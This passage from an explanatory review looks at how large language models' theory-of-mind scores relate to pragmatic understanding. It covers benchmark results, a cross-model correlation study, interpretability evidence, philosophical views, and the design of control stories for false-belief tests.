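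On MMToM-QA, the gain also came mostly from questions about a character's goals. GPT-4o's score rose from 85.3 to 91.0 per cent on beliefs and from 43.5 to 85.7 on goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell slightly on beliefs, from 93.3 to 92.7, but rose from 51.5 to 89.0 on goals. Both models were already good at the belief questions without help.

The method has no separate step for implied meaning. If a character drops a hint and the model misses it, the error would count as a failure of parsing or of reasoning, depending on the step in which it appeared. Yi and colleagues show that theory-of-mind scores depend heavily on other abilities, but not how much they depend on pragmatics.

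### Do the two abilities go together?

If models use the same mechanisms to understand speakers and to reason about beliefs, those that do well at one should do well at the other. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 open models on 16 pragmatics datasets and 22 theory-of-mind datasets. The correlation between the models' average scores on the two groups of datasets was 0.68.

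Larger models do better at most things, so some correlation was likely anyway. After allowing for a model's size and type of training, the researchers found that its theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language score did. But the language score came from one test of grammar and one of simple inference, so a broader reasoning ability could still explain the link. The datasets also overlap in content, because the classification used for the theory-of-mind datasets counts understanding nonliteral communication as one of seven kinds of theory of mind.

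They also predicted that accuracy would not depend on whether a dataset tested pragmatics or theory of mind, once they controlled for which model was tested. They found no difference, but the margin of error was so wide that they could have missed a substantial one. Even equal scores would be weak evidence that the two abilities rely on the same mechanism, because a model can score equally well on tests of unrelated abilities.

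Looking inside the models could give more direct evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues borrowed a method from brain imaging to search for units that respond more strongly to stories that require theory of mind than to control stories. They report causal evidence that such units support theory of mind, but describe the overall case for shared mechanisms as suggestive.

### Confound or part of the target?

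Pragmatics may overlap with theory of mind, although calling it a confound assumes that the two are separate. On Grice's account, a listener who infers "not all" from "some" has to consider what the speaker knows. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes pragmatics in people as drawing on both the brain's language network and a network for inferring mental states. Strachan and colleagues counted hints and irony among their theory-of-mind tests, and in PILAPS, asking models about the speaker's thoughts improved their reading of television dialogue. If the two do overlap, removing every pragmatic inference from a test would remove some of what it should measure.

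According to Westra, the philosopher Peter Carruthers takes the idea further, arguing that a child in a false-belief test has to use theory of mind three times: to attribute a belief to Sally, to interpret the experimenter's question, and to choose a reply that will tell the experimenter the right thing. On this view, a child who misreads the question has failed at theory of mind, though not at attributing a belief to Sally.

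Other researchers hold that one ability can exist without the other. Lombardi and Lenci take a middle position, arguing that some implicatures need only pragmatic competence while others require the listener to attribute an intention. If A asks what happened to the roast beef and B replies, "The dog is looking very happy," A has to work out why B mentions the dog. But a reader seems to need only some knowledge of picnics to infer from "John unpacked the picnic. The beer was warm" that the beer was part of the picnic.

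They wrote 708 items covering eight kinds of implicature and compared models' results on them with results on 64 false-belief tasks, 40 conventional indirect requests and 24 irony items. Their January 2026 abstract gives no results. If models handled the picnic items well but failed the roast-beef items and the false-belief tasks, that would support the division. Most of the models that Kou and colleagues tested made little use of what the speaker knew when interpreting "some". This is already some evidence that models can draw an implicature without considering the speaker's mind, though people may do it differently.

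When scoring, it helps to distinguish inferences about the characters from inferences about the tester. A test of social understanding can fairly include understanding a hint that one character gives another. But interpreting the test question means inferring the tester's intentions, and even if that takes theory of mind, it distorts a score meant to show what the model can infer about Sally. In the curtain story, the test is meant to measure whether the model recognizes Lisa's ignorance, and how much certainty the tester expects is a confound.

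A control story without any beliefs can help separate reasoning about beliefs from the reading of speakers. Brain-imaging researchers already compare false-belief stories with stories about pictures that contain false information. For example, someone photographs the chocolate in the cupboard and then moves it to the drawer, and the question is where the chocolate is in the photograph. A model that answers "the drawer" has lost track of the story or misread the question. If it answers correctly but still gives "the drawer" when asked where Maxi will look in the false-belief story, the experimenter can add "first" to that question and see whether the answer changes.
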